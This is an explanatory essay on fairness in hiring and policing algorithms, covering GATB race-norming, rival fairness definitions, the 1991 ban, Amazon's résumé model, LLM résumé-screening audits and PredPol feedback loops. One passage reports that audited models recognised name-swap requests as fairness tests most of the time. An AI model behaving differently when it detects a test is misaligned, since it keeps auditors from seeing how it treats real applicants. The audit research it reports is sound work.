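The simplest way to give every group the same selection rate is to score each group separately. The US government did this in the 1980s with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests for job seekers. Public job offices converted each applicant's score into a rank among people of the same race, which let them refer similar proportions of Black, Hispanic and white applicants to employers. Congress banned the practice in 1991, and the ban also covers some methods that computer scientists have since proposed to make hiring algorithms fair.

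### How job offices used the test

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, helped state job offices match people with vacancies. The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) dated from 1947, but the offices seldom relied on it. They filled most vacancies with people who happened to be in the office, and researchers had compared test scores with job performance in only a few hundred of the country's thousands of occupations. By 1980, the agency had pooled the results of many such studies and concluded that the test predicted performance in nearly every job, including those nobody had studied.

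The agency then designed a referral system around the test. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the system in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), and the National Academies' chapter *The VG-GATB Program* describes how it worked. New job seekers took the test, and staff entered their scores in a file. When an employer reported a vacancy, staff assigned the job to one of five families and searched the file in order, starting with the highest score for that family. They gave veterans priority and applied any other requirements from the employer, such as experience. Forty states had introduced the system in at least one office by 1989.

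*The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, reports that Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation lower than white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) Referring the highest scorers first would therefore produce few minority referrals, and employers who relied on those referrals could face disparate-impact claims. The agency feared that employers would then avoid the test. It expected the adjustment to make the test somewhat less useful, but still better than other ways of achieving a racially balanced workforce.

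### Converting scores within racial groups

The conversion had three steps:

1. Staff combined the applicant's results into measures of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor ability, then weighted these to produce a score for each job family.
2. They looked up that score in a table for the applicant's group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly white and Asian). The table gave a percentile, the applicant's rank on a scale of 1 to 100 among a sample of workers from the same group.
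3. They ranked all applicants together by percentile and referred those at the top.

For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile score of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for a white or Asian applicant. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. Applicants did not know their scores had been adjusted. A handout in Virginia told them that a score of 50 meant they had done better than 49 percent of test takers nationwide, according to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991). The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* defended the adjustment but called this secrecy deceptive.

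Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, and B's average is one standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is A's average, 50% of A will pass but only 16% of B, because A's average is at the 84th percentile of B. The impact ratio is therefore 0.32. After conversion, the average member of each group is at the 50th percentile, so a cut-off of 50 passes half of each group. This has the same effect as adding one standard deviation to every score in B, or lowering B's cut-off by that amount.

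Conversion guarantees equal selection rates only if the applicants resemble the people in the tables. The Employment Service had pooled workers from many jobs, and the National Academies committee used an example with two jobs to show how this could mislead. Minority applicants scored six points lower on average in each job, but most of them wanted the job that had lower scores overall, so the gap in the pooled scores was seven points. A conversion based on that gap would overcorrect in both jobs.

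The committee also looked at 72 real jobs. The middle half had gaps between 0.65 and 1.10 standard deviations, although chance explains part of that spread. Suppose the conversion adds 0.9 standard deviations to every score in group B, and an employer hires only people who score as high as the top tenth of group A. If the real gap is 1.10, about 6.9% of group B will pass, an impact ratio of 0.69. If the gap is 0.65, about 15% of group B will pass, so group A will have the lower pass rate, with an impact ratio of 0.66. Both results fail the four-fifths rule, even though the adjustment is about right for the average job.

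### Competing definitions of a fair test

Psychologists had argued since the 1960s about what makes a selection test fair, a debate that *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) surveys for machine-learning researchers. Their definitions of fairness are easiest to compare on real data, and the committee used a study of 136 carpenters who took the GATB and whose supervisors rated their work. The cut-offs for passing the test and for counting as a good worker were arbitrary.

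| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 |

T. Anne Cleary (1968) held that a test is fair if people with the same score do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. This resembles calibration. Among the carpenters who passed, 87% of the white workers were good, compared with 62% of the Black workers, so a pass overstated how well Black carpenters would do. By this definition, the test was unfair to white carpenters. (A pass covers a range of scores, however, and white carpenters who passed may have scored higher within that range.)

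Robert Thorndike (1971) wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who could succeed. Among white carpenters, 69 passed and 71 were good workers, a ratio of 0.97. Among Black carpenters, 13 passed and 16 were good workers, a ratio of 0.81, so by this standard the test looks unfair to them. Miconi later applied the same ratio to COMPAS.

Nancy Cole (1973) considered a test fair only if capable people had the same chance of selection in every group. The test passed 85% of good white carpenters but only 50% of good Black carpenters, so under her definition it was unfair to Black carpenters by a wider margin.

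These definitions would require very different numbers of Black carpenters to pass. In fact, 13 passed. Cleary's definition would probably require fewer, and Thorndike's 15 or 16. Gottfredson estimated that Cole's would require 31, because a cut-off low enough to pass 14 of the 16 good workers would also pass 17 of the 29 poor ones. Equal selection rates would require 34.

Richard Darlington (1971) expressed the conflict in terms of correlations, but it is simpler to see in the gaps between group averages. Let *r* be the correlation between test scores and job performance within each group, and let *g* be the gap in average performance, measured in standard deviations. Each definition then permits a different gap in average test scores.

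| A test is fair if... | Permitted gap in scores | If r = 0.3 and g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| people with the same score perform equally well on average (Cleary) | g / r | 1.00 |
| the gap in scores equals the gap in performance (close to Thorndike) | g | 0.30 |
| people who perform equally well have the same average score (close to Cole) | g × r | 0.09 |
| the groups have the same average score | 0 | 0 |

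In the entry for Cleary, a performance gap of *g* corresponds to a score gap of *g*/*r* because a person who scores one standard deviation higher will perform, on average, only *r* standard deviations better. All four definitions agree if the groups perform equally well. If they don't, the three definitions close to those of Cleary, Thorndike and Cole agree when the test is perfect (*r* = 1), but the fourth still differs.

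Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick (1976) found that some of the definitions also conflicted with the equivalent rules for rejection. Cole's definition gives capable applicants from each group an equal chance of selection. It seems just as reasonable to give unsuitable applicants from each group an equal chance of rejection, but one cut-off per group can seldom achieve both. Petersen and Novick argued that employers should instead state how much they value each kind of correct decision and how much they want to avoid each kind of mistake. Specialists in testing therefore knew about this kind of conflict forty years before Chouldechova, Kleinberg and others proved their theorems about risk scores.

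### What the National Academy of Sciences recommended

The Academy's committee estimated that GATB scores had an average correlation of 0.3 with supervisors' ratings, and that the figure was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of the jobs studied. With a correlation of 0.3, which is modest, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker.

A weak test also rejects a larger share of capable people from the group with lower scores, even if it is fair by Cleary's definition. In the example with groups A and B, B's average score is one standard deviation lower than A's. If the correlation between score and performance is 0.3, and people with the same score perform equally well on average in both groups, B's average performance is only 0.3 standard deviations lower. A worker counts as capable here if they perform at least as well as the average member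 of A. Half of A and 38% of B are capable, which gives the following results.

| | Group A | Group B, raw scores | Group B, converted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Capable applicants who pass | 60% | 23% | 62% |
| People who pass and turn out capable, as a share of all who pass | 60% | 56% | 47% |

On raw scores, a capable applicant from A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from B. The committee stressed that racial bias in the test did not cause these errors, since capable people with low scores lose out whatever their race. But more minority applicants had low scores, and the committee thought it unfair for a test's weaknesses to burden people whom discrimination had already harmed. The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* advised the government to keep adjusting scores when choosing whom to refer.

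It also described an adjustment that would shrink as the test became more accurate, reaching zero for a perfect test. If *m* is the gap in average scores and *r* is the correlation between scores and job performance, adding (1 − *r*²)*m* to each score in the lower-scoring group gives people who perform equally well the same average score. With a correlation of 0.3, this adds 91% of the gap, so it hardly differs from full conversion.

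The committee calculated that conversion would reduce the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the test slightly overpredicted how well Black workers would do. These figures come from a smaller set of studies in which the test was less accurate. The loss would be trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three, but larger for one choosing among 10 or 20. Without conversion, an office that referred 20% of majority applicants would refer about 4% of minority applicants.

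To reduce the harm to white applicants, the committee suggested referring everyone who would qualify under either the raw or the converted ranking. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks for four candidates. The top four are three white candidates and one Black candidate under the raw ranking, and one white candidate and three Black candidates under the converted ranking. The combined list has six people, so no one loses a referral, but all six compete for the same two jobs.

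Another option was to build a test with a smaller gap between Black and white candidates. After a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to prefer licensing-exam questions that at least 40% of candidates answered correctly and on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. The gap in test results shrank only modestly. Very easy and very hard questions tend to show the smallest gaps, and the 40% rule excluded the hard ones. The committee rejected this approach because it would make the test less accurate without removing much of the disparity.

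### The case that conversion was discrimination

The Justice Department had objected to the conversion in 1986, which led the Department of Labor to request the Academy's study. William Bradford Reynolds, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, argued that the conversion classified applicants by race and favored some over others on that basis. In his view, the law allowed racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy severe and persistent discrimination by a particular employer. The Employment Service applied its preferences whether or not an employer had ever discriminated.

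Supporters also had precedents, which the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* reviews. One appeals court had approved adding 250 points to minority candidates' scores on a promotion exam, but the evidence in that case showed that the exam underestimated how well those candidates would perform. The GATB, if anything, slightly overestimated Black workers' performance. The same court later upheld a settlement that adjusted scores simply because an exam had an adverse racial impact. But two other appeals courts rejected similar measures in 1987, so the legal position was unsettled.

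Gottfredson criticized the committee's reasoning as well as the policy. The committee justified the adjustment on the grounds that test errors hurt capable people who score low, but low-scoring white applicants received no help. Offices referred the highest scorers first, so the minority applicants who benefited most often were those with relatively high scores. Gottfredson also recalculated the carpenter example with scores adjusted to meet Cole's definition. Among Black workers, the number of good workers who failed fell from 8 to 2, while the number of poor workers who passed rose from 5 to 17. Gottfredson argued that the committee had presented a political choice between these errors as a scientific finding.

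That criticism is persuasive about the choice of definition. In the table for groups A and B, a person who cares most about capable applicants will prefer the converted scores, and one who wants a pass to mean the same for everyone will prefer the raw scores. Gottfredson's complaint that the committee underestimated the test's accuracy matters less, because the committee's formula would still add 75% of the gap even if the correlation were 0.5.

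### The 1991 ban

By 1991, offices in more than 30 states were converting scores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Critics called the practice race-norming, and it became a political liability for supporters of a new civil rights bill, whom opponents accused of promoting quotas. A House committee rejected an early proposal to ban the practice, but the bill's sponsors later accepted a ban.

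Under the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), as published by the EEOC, employers, employment agencies and unions may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers referral and promotion as well as hiring. Its wording makes no exception for small adjustments, good intentions or tests that underestimate a group. It does not mention age or disability, which other laws cover.

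The same Act wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII. An employer whose test passes 50% of one group and 16% of another may therefore have to justify the test, but is not allowed to close the gap by adjusting scores by race. JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race Norming* (1991) reported that the Labor Department had told state offices to stop the conversions. Most of the offices then stopped using the GATB for referrals, because unadjusted scores exposed them to lawsuits.

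Some employers turned to banding, which treats scores as equal if the difference between them could easily be due to measurement error. Gottfredson gives the example of the Wonderlic, a short ability test with a reliability of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(2 × (1 − 0.88)), or 0.49 standard deviations, and a 95% band is 1.96 times as wide, or 0.96 standard deviations. That is almost as wide as the average gap between Black and white test takers, which was 0.97 standard deviations. But Gottfredson found that banding substantially removed disparate impact only if employers moved the band down as they hired and preferred minority applicants within each band, which made race part of the decision again.

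### Group-specific thresholds in machine learning

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a modern counterpart of the conversion. Their method corrects a finished model without retraining it. A developer takes a sample of people whose groups, scores and true outcomes are known, and calculates each group's error rates at every threshold. To meet Cole's definition, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, the developer sets each group's threshold to select the same share of its suitable people. To equalize false positive rates as well, the developer may have to choose at random between two thresholds for some people. This random choice makes decisions about the better-predicted group less accurate.

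Applying this method to groups A and B would lower B's cut-off by about 0.94 standard deviations, almost as much as the Employment Service's conversion did. About 60% of capable applicants and 40% of the others would then pass in each group. But the 1991 Act specifically forbids US employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on a hiring test. Choosing at random between thresholds would not help, because the applicant's group would still affect the odds. The method may still be available for uses such as medical screening, where the ban on adjusting employment tests does not apply.

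An employer might argue that a résumé-ranking program is not an "employment related test", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Even if a court agreed, Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently because of race or sex would still apply.

Other methods act earlier, while the model is learning. A developer can give some training records more weight, add a penalty for unequal selection rates, or train many models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict equally well. The finished model then applies one formula and one cut-off to everyone, without using anyone's group. Companies that sell hiring models with fairness constraints rely on this distinction. The argument is that no applicant's race changes their result, so nobody has adjusted a score. Choosing among equally accurate models seems easiest to defend, since an employer has to choose one anyway.

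A penalty is harder to defend if it works through a proxy. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in a certain district, and that living there is unrelated to scores within each group. If the passing score is A's average, adding 1.5 standard deviations to the score of everyone in the district would let about 59% of each group pass. But only 16% of B's members who live elsewhere would still pass, compared with 93% of A's members who live in the district. The model would not use race, but the only reason for the bonus would be its effect on racial groups. A court could see this as indirectly altering results on the basis of race.

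Courts have not settled where the line falls between designing a test and altering its results. Supporters of training-time methods can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court allowed employers to consider fairness to all races while designing a test. Opponents can reply that Justice Kennedy cited the 1991 ban in the same case, as the National Association of Scholars' *The Score* notes. The line is also less clear for a model that its developer keeps retraining, because last month's results help determine next month's formula.

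## Résumé screeners that are not told an applicant's sex or race

An employer that is not allowed to adjust scores by race or sex can try leaving both out of the data. Without a field for sex, a screening program can't base a separate rule for women on it. But other words on a résumé can still lead the program to treat women differently, as Amazon found when it tried to automate its hiring.

### Amazon's experimental model

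In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to review applicants' résumés. The Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin described the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relying on five people who knew about it. The team created 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

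By 2015 the company had realized that the tool did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

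Dastin did not report which outcome the models predicted, so the exact cause of the penalty is unclear. The penalty could arise if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the models rated résumés by their resemblance to those of past applicants. A shortage of women in the records would not be enough to produce it if the models predicted whom Amazon hired and Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate.

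Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. The people who spoke to Dastin said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Anyone reading the list of terms would notice "women's", but few would suspect "executed", which also describes real work.

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

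### How proxies reveal a hidden trait

Many weak clues in a résumé can together reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose half the applicants are women, and each feature of a résumé matches the applicant's sex 60% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose also that the features are independent of one another among applicants of the same sex. A program that guesses by majority vote from five features is correct if at least three match, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. With 25 features it is correct about 85% of the time, and with 101 features about 98%.

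Accuracy improves with more features because the expected number of matches grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only with its square root. With 101 features, about 61 will match on average, give or take five, and a majority is only 51. If an engineer deleted half of these features, the guess would still be correct about 93% of the time. Real features overlap, since a graduate of a women's college is also more likely to mention a women's club, so accuracy rises more slowly than in this example, but a résumé contains hundreds of words that could serve as features.

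A model can disadvantage women without guessing anyone's sex. Training gives each term whatever weight helps predict the label, so if the label favors men, terms that are more common among men tend to gain weight. Suppose each of the 101 features adds 0.01 stars if it is typical of men and subtracts 0.01 if it is typical of women. Men will then gain 0.2 stars on average and women will lose 0.2, a gap of 0.4, even though no single feature changes anyone's score by more than 0.02.

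Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, are good at finding such clues. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models résumés that omitted names and nationalities and listed the same languages. The résumés differed only in a passage about activities and interests, written to suggest one of five ethnic backgrounds. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always correct when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German résumés written by language models, gender was still easy to recover after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording. The clues were a small set of word choices, much like Amazon's verbs. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

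A model that can infer a trait from a résumé does not necessarily use it to score the applicant. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to score the same résumés for a job, any ethnic difference in scores that the minority groups shared was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Features without group information

Computer scientists have tried to remove information about an applicant's group from the whole résumé, rather than deleting suspicious words one at a time. They use an encoder, a program that converts each résumé into a new set of numbers, called features. Its designer trains it to keep whatever predicts success in the job and remove whatever reveals the applicant's group. One common method trains a second program to predict the group from the features, and adjusts the encoder until those predictions are no better than chance. Designers hope that any model using these features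 will be fair, whoever builds it and whatever job it is for.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no encoder can guarantee this in general. Their first result concerns changes in who applies. A rule that selects some people and rejects others must select someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If only people like these two apply, the groups' selection rates are 100% and 0%. Only a rule that gives everyone the same answer avoids this.

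Real pools are less extreme, but ordinary differences can matter too. Suppose a rule selects everyone with a certain certificate, which 40% of both men and women hold in the test data. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for the next vacancy hold it, the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.6.

Another of their theorems applies even if the pool stays the same. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a warehouse that needs typists and loaders. Half of each sex type well, while 60 of the men and 30 of the women can lift the required weight, and the two abilities are unrelated. Features that identify the loaders perfectly would also let a manager choose typists by their strength, who would then include 60% of the men who type well but only 30% of the women. Lechner and colleagues proved that if two tasks differ, and the groups qualify at different rates for at least one of them, no set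 of features can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while forcing every rule to have equal error rates across groups on both. The theorem means that features this accurate cannot prevent every misuse, but it does not rule out every fair use, since a sensible manager would not choose typists by strength.

They also proved that deleting the same feature can make an accurate model fairer or less fair, depending on which other features remain. The dates of parental leave could be such a feature. If a model counts the projects a person finished in the past five years, it may underrate women who took leave unless it is also given the dates. If it uses a skills test instead of the project count, the dates may only help it reproduce past managers' prejudice against people who took leave.

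Matsui Smola and Smola proved a related result for a single task. When base rates differ, features that are unrelated to group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, cannot help predict that outcome. In the example from the start, 50% of group A and 20% of group B are suited to the job. Suppose a share *u* of suited applicants and a share *v* of unsuited ones have some feature, and that these shares are the same in both groups. The share of all applicants with the feature is then 0.5*u* + 0.5*v* in A and 0.2*u* + 0.8*v* in B. For the feature to be unrelated to group overall, these totals must be equal, which requires *u* = *v*. Suited and unsuited applicants are then equally likely to have the feature, so it cannot help an employer choose between them.

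Allowing some unfairness makes prediction possible again. For a yes-or-no decision, the result becomes

share of suited selected − share of unsuited selected ≤ (gap in selection rates + largest gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The system in the first table selected 80% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones, a difference of 60 points. Its error rates were equal, its selection rates differed by 18 points and the base rates differed by 30 points, so the limit on that difference was 18/30, or 60 points. The system therefore predicted as well as the limit allows. If the employer wanted to cut the gap in selection rates to 5 points and keep the error rates equal, the difference between suited and unsuited applicants could be at most 17 points. The employer might then select 58% of suited applicants and 41% of unsuited ones, which is not much better than a lottery.

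*Fair Representation* (2021) draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar mathematics. It shows that when base rates are equal, suitable features can meet seven group fairness criteria exactly, and that when base rates differ, they can guarantee approximate fairness on all seven. These guarantees still depend on the population, which is the weakness Lechner and colleagues identified.

Removing group information can create new disparities. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this on several datasets after widening the differences in base rates. With Dutch data, removing as much group information as they could reduced the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 1 but increased the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. The model's chance of correctly ranking a random pair of people with different outcomes also fell from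 90% to 71%. With the COMPAS data, however, the gap in error rates fell slightly, from 15 points to 11.

They had better results with a narrower method that removed group information only among people with the same outcome. With the Dutch data, this reduced the gap in error rates to 3 points and hardly affected accuracy, although the selection rates still differed by 27 points. It also held up better when the researchers trained models on groups with equal base rates and then made the rates unequal. Full removal let the gap in selection rates grow from 2 points to 19, while the narrower method kept the gap in error rates at 5 points or less. This protection holds only if suited people in each group still look the same to the model as they did before, and unsuited people do too.

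### Changing only the name

Most employers that use language models to read résumés do not build the models and cannot inspect or clean the training data. Researchers therefore test the finished models, using a method that economists developed to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of white Americans received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with names typical of Black Americans.

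In a name-swap test of a language model, researchers submit the same résumé twice and change only the name, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the name. But names also suggest social class, so the effect may not be due to race alone.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on résumés with names associated with different races and sexes. Embedding models convert texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare for similarity, so a recruiter can use them to find the résumés closest to a job description. White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. These percentages measure how often one group did significantly better, not by how much.

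### Realistic prompts and edits inside the model

In early tests, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the difference in how chatbots treated applicants with different names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that this success depended on the tests being artificially simple.

The researchers took real résumés from the information technology sector, varied the names and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a short, plain prompt, interview rates barely differed by race or sex. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then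 differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Wilson and Caliskan had found the opposite for race and, mostly, for sex.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Three leading models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and the models answered only yes or no. The gap vanished when the researchers asked for written reasoning first, then returned when they added the 10% limit. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

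Removing names did not eliminate the bias. When the researchers replaced names with membership in a college alumni network, models favored candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. In one test, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the models' written explanations never mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

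Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of many layers. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with race.
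2. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, say at 3 and at 1, and calculate the midpoint, 2.
3. Whenever the model reads a résumé, set the value along that direction to 2 for every word and at every layer, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

They did the same for sex. The edits reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. They also worked for the college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the directions using simple invented scenarios. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

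This is more reliable than a written warning, but the evidence for it is test results, not a proof. A model may represent race in ways that a single direction does not capture. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. An employer also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent out models online do not usually provide.

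### The audits of 2026

Newer audits are larger, but they disagree about the direction of bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements, using 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or white. Each model was asked whether to offer each candidate a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points a large field experiment found among American employers.

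Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers at first overcorrected for the old bias. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one older model.

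Many decisions can also change even when the average gap is small. Even the most consistent of the 14 models gave the two candidates different answers in 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since another name from the same group might also have changed the answer, but the result still depended on something irrelevant to the job.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less bias in five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference once they allowed for the number of tests. In hiring, the shares of Black and white names shortlisted differed by 0.2 points, within the margin of error. But they used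 only 12 basic profiles for each field, so the result may not hold for very different résumés.

Other recent studies found bias in the older direction, favoring men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each person's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by between 1.0% and 2.8%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, so a man might be "technical" and a woman "understanding". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

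*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models, varying both the job advertisement and the candidate, whose sex or race was stated. Women received lower recommendation scores when the advertisement used masculine wording such as "competitive" and "decisive", and non-white candidates received lower scores when it asked for "seamless cultural fit". The advertisements with masculine wording also had different job titles, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording on women's scores from the effect of the job title.

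These results do not necessarily contradict each other. A model could select more women for interviews and still predict lower pay for them. A small model given an explicit label may also produce different results from a large model given only a name. A single audit therefore cannot show that a model is unbiased in every use. These studies also tested general-purpose models, not complete commercial products such as the one at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

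The design of an audit can also create apparent bias or hide real bias. Chen and Xiao had models choose between pairs of résumés. When they did not allow ties, one comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would be far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first or had more text. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

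Obvious tests may be uninformative for another reason. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the standard test, in which identical résumés have different names, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all the candidates equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among résumés of varying quality. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still detected no penalty for Black names in hiring.

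### Why name-swap tests and selection rates can disagree

A program can pass every name-swap test and still select groups at very different rates. A program that selects everyone with a certain certificate ignores names, so changing a name never changes the result. But if 50% of men and 30% of women hold the certificate, the impact ratio is 0.6. Deleting names from résumés before the program reads them guarantees a perfect result on the name-swap test, but it doesn't limit the gap in selection rates.

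Conversely, the GATB conversion aimed at equal selection rates but would have failed a swap test, because changing only an applicant's recorded race from white to Black could move a raw score of 300 from the 38th percentile to the 79th.

A swap test checks whether one person's result would change if only the signal of their group changed. Parikh and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test while its decisions remain correlated with group membership, because qualifications or other facts may differ between groups. Making the decisions independent of group may require treating similar people from different groups differently.

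Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure both effects at once. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and experience appear in realistic combinations. They divided the effect of race or sex on a model's scores into two main parts, one that passes through education and work experience and another that passes through names and addresses. They estimated the second by asking how scores would change if people kept their qualifications but had the names and addresses typical of another group.

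Suppose better qualifications raise group A's average score by 4 points, while a bias in favor of B's names and addresses raises B's average by 4. The two effects cancel, as the two biases did in Ferrara's example. A name-swap test could still reveal the bias. Without that bias, the test would show no bias, but A's average would be 4 points higher than B's. In tests of eight models, Yu and colleagues identified five patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons miss.

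The method depends on deciding in advance which facts about an applicant are legitimate to consider. It treats education as a qualification and address as a proxy. But an employer might need someone who lives nearby, and a degree requirement can exclude capable people from a job that doesn't need a degree.

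## Predictive policing and records that police themselves produce

Changing a system's inputs does not correct the outcomes it learns to predict. In policing, those outcomes come from records that depend partly on where officers go and whom they stop. If a police force uses these records to decide where to send officers next, its past decisions can shape future ones, even if the software contains no information about race.

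### What PredPol predicts

Some predictive policing systems forecast who will commit a crime, and others forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, once among the best-known American products, divided a city into small boxes and listed those with the highest predicted crime for each day, so that officers could patrol them. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

The method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. A burglar may similarly return to the same street. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for one box:

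λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day, μ is the box's usual rate and tᵢ is the date of each past crime. Each crime is expected to trigger θ more, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.05, or one crime every 20 days, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary then raises the forecast from 0.05 to 0.07, and a week later it has fallen to 0.06.

Police records contain crimes that the public reported and crimes that officers discovered on patrol. A burglary that nobody reports and no officer discovers does not affect the forecast. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol therefore predicts where police will record incidents, which may differ from where crimes happen.

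### Drug crime in Oakland

Measuring that difference requires crime data that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a national health survey and a simulated population matching Oakland, California's census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was similar almost everywhere, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

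Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly selected areas that already had too many records relative to estimated drug use. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

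A second simulation added 20% more crime to the records wherever the algorithm sent officers, on the assumption that they would find it there. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places the algorithm had already chosen.

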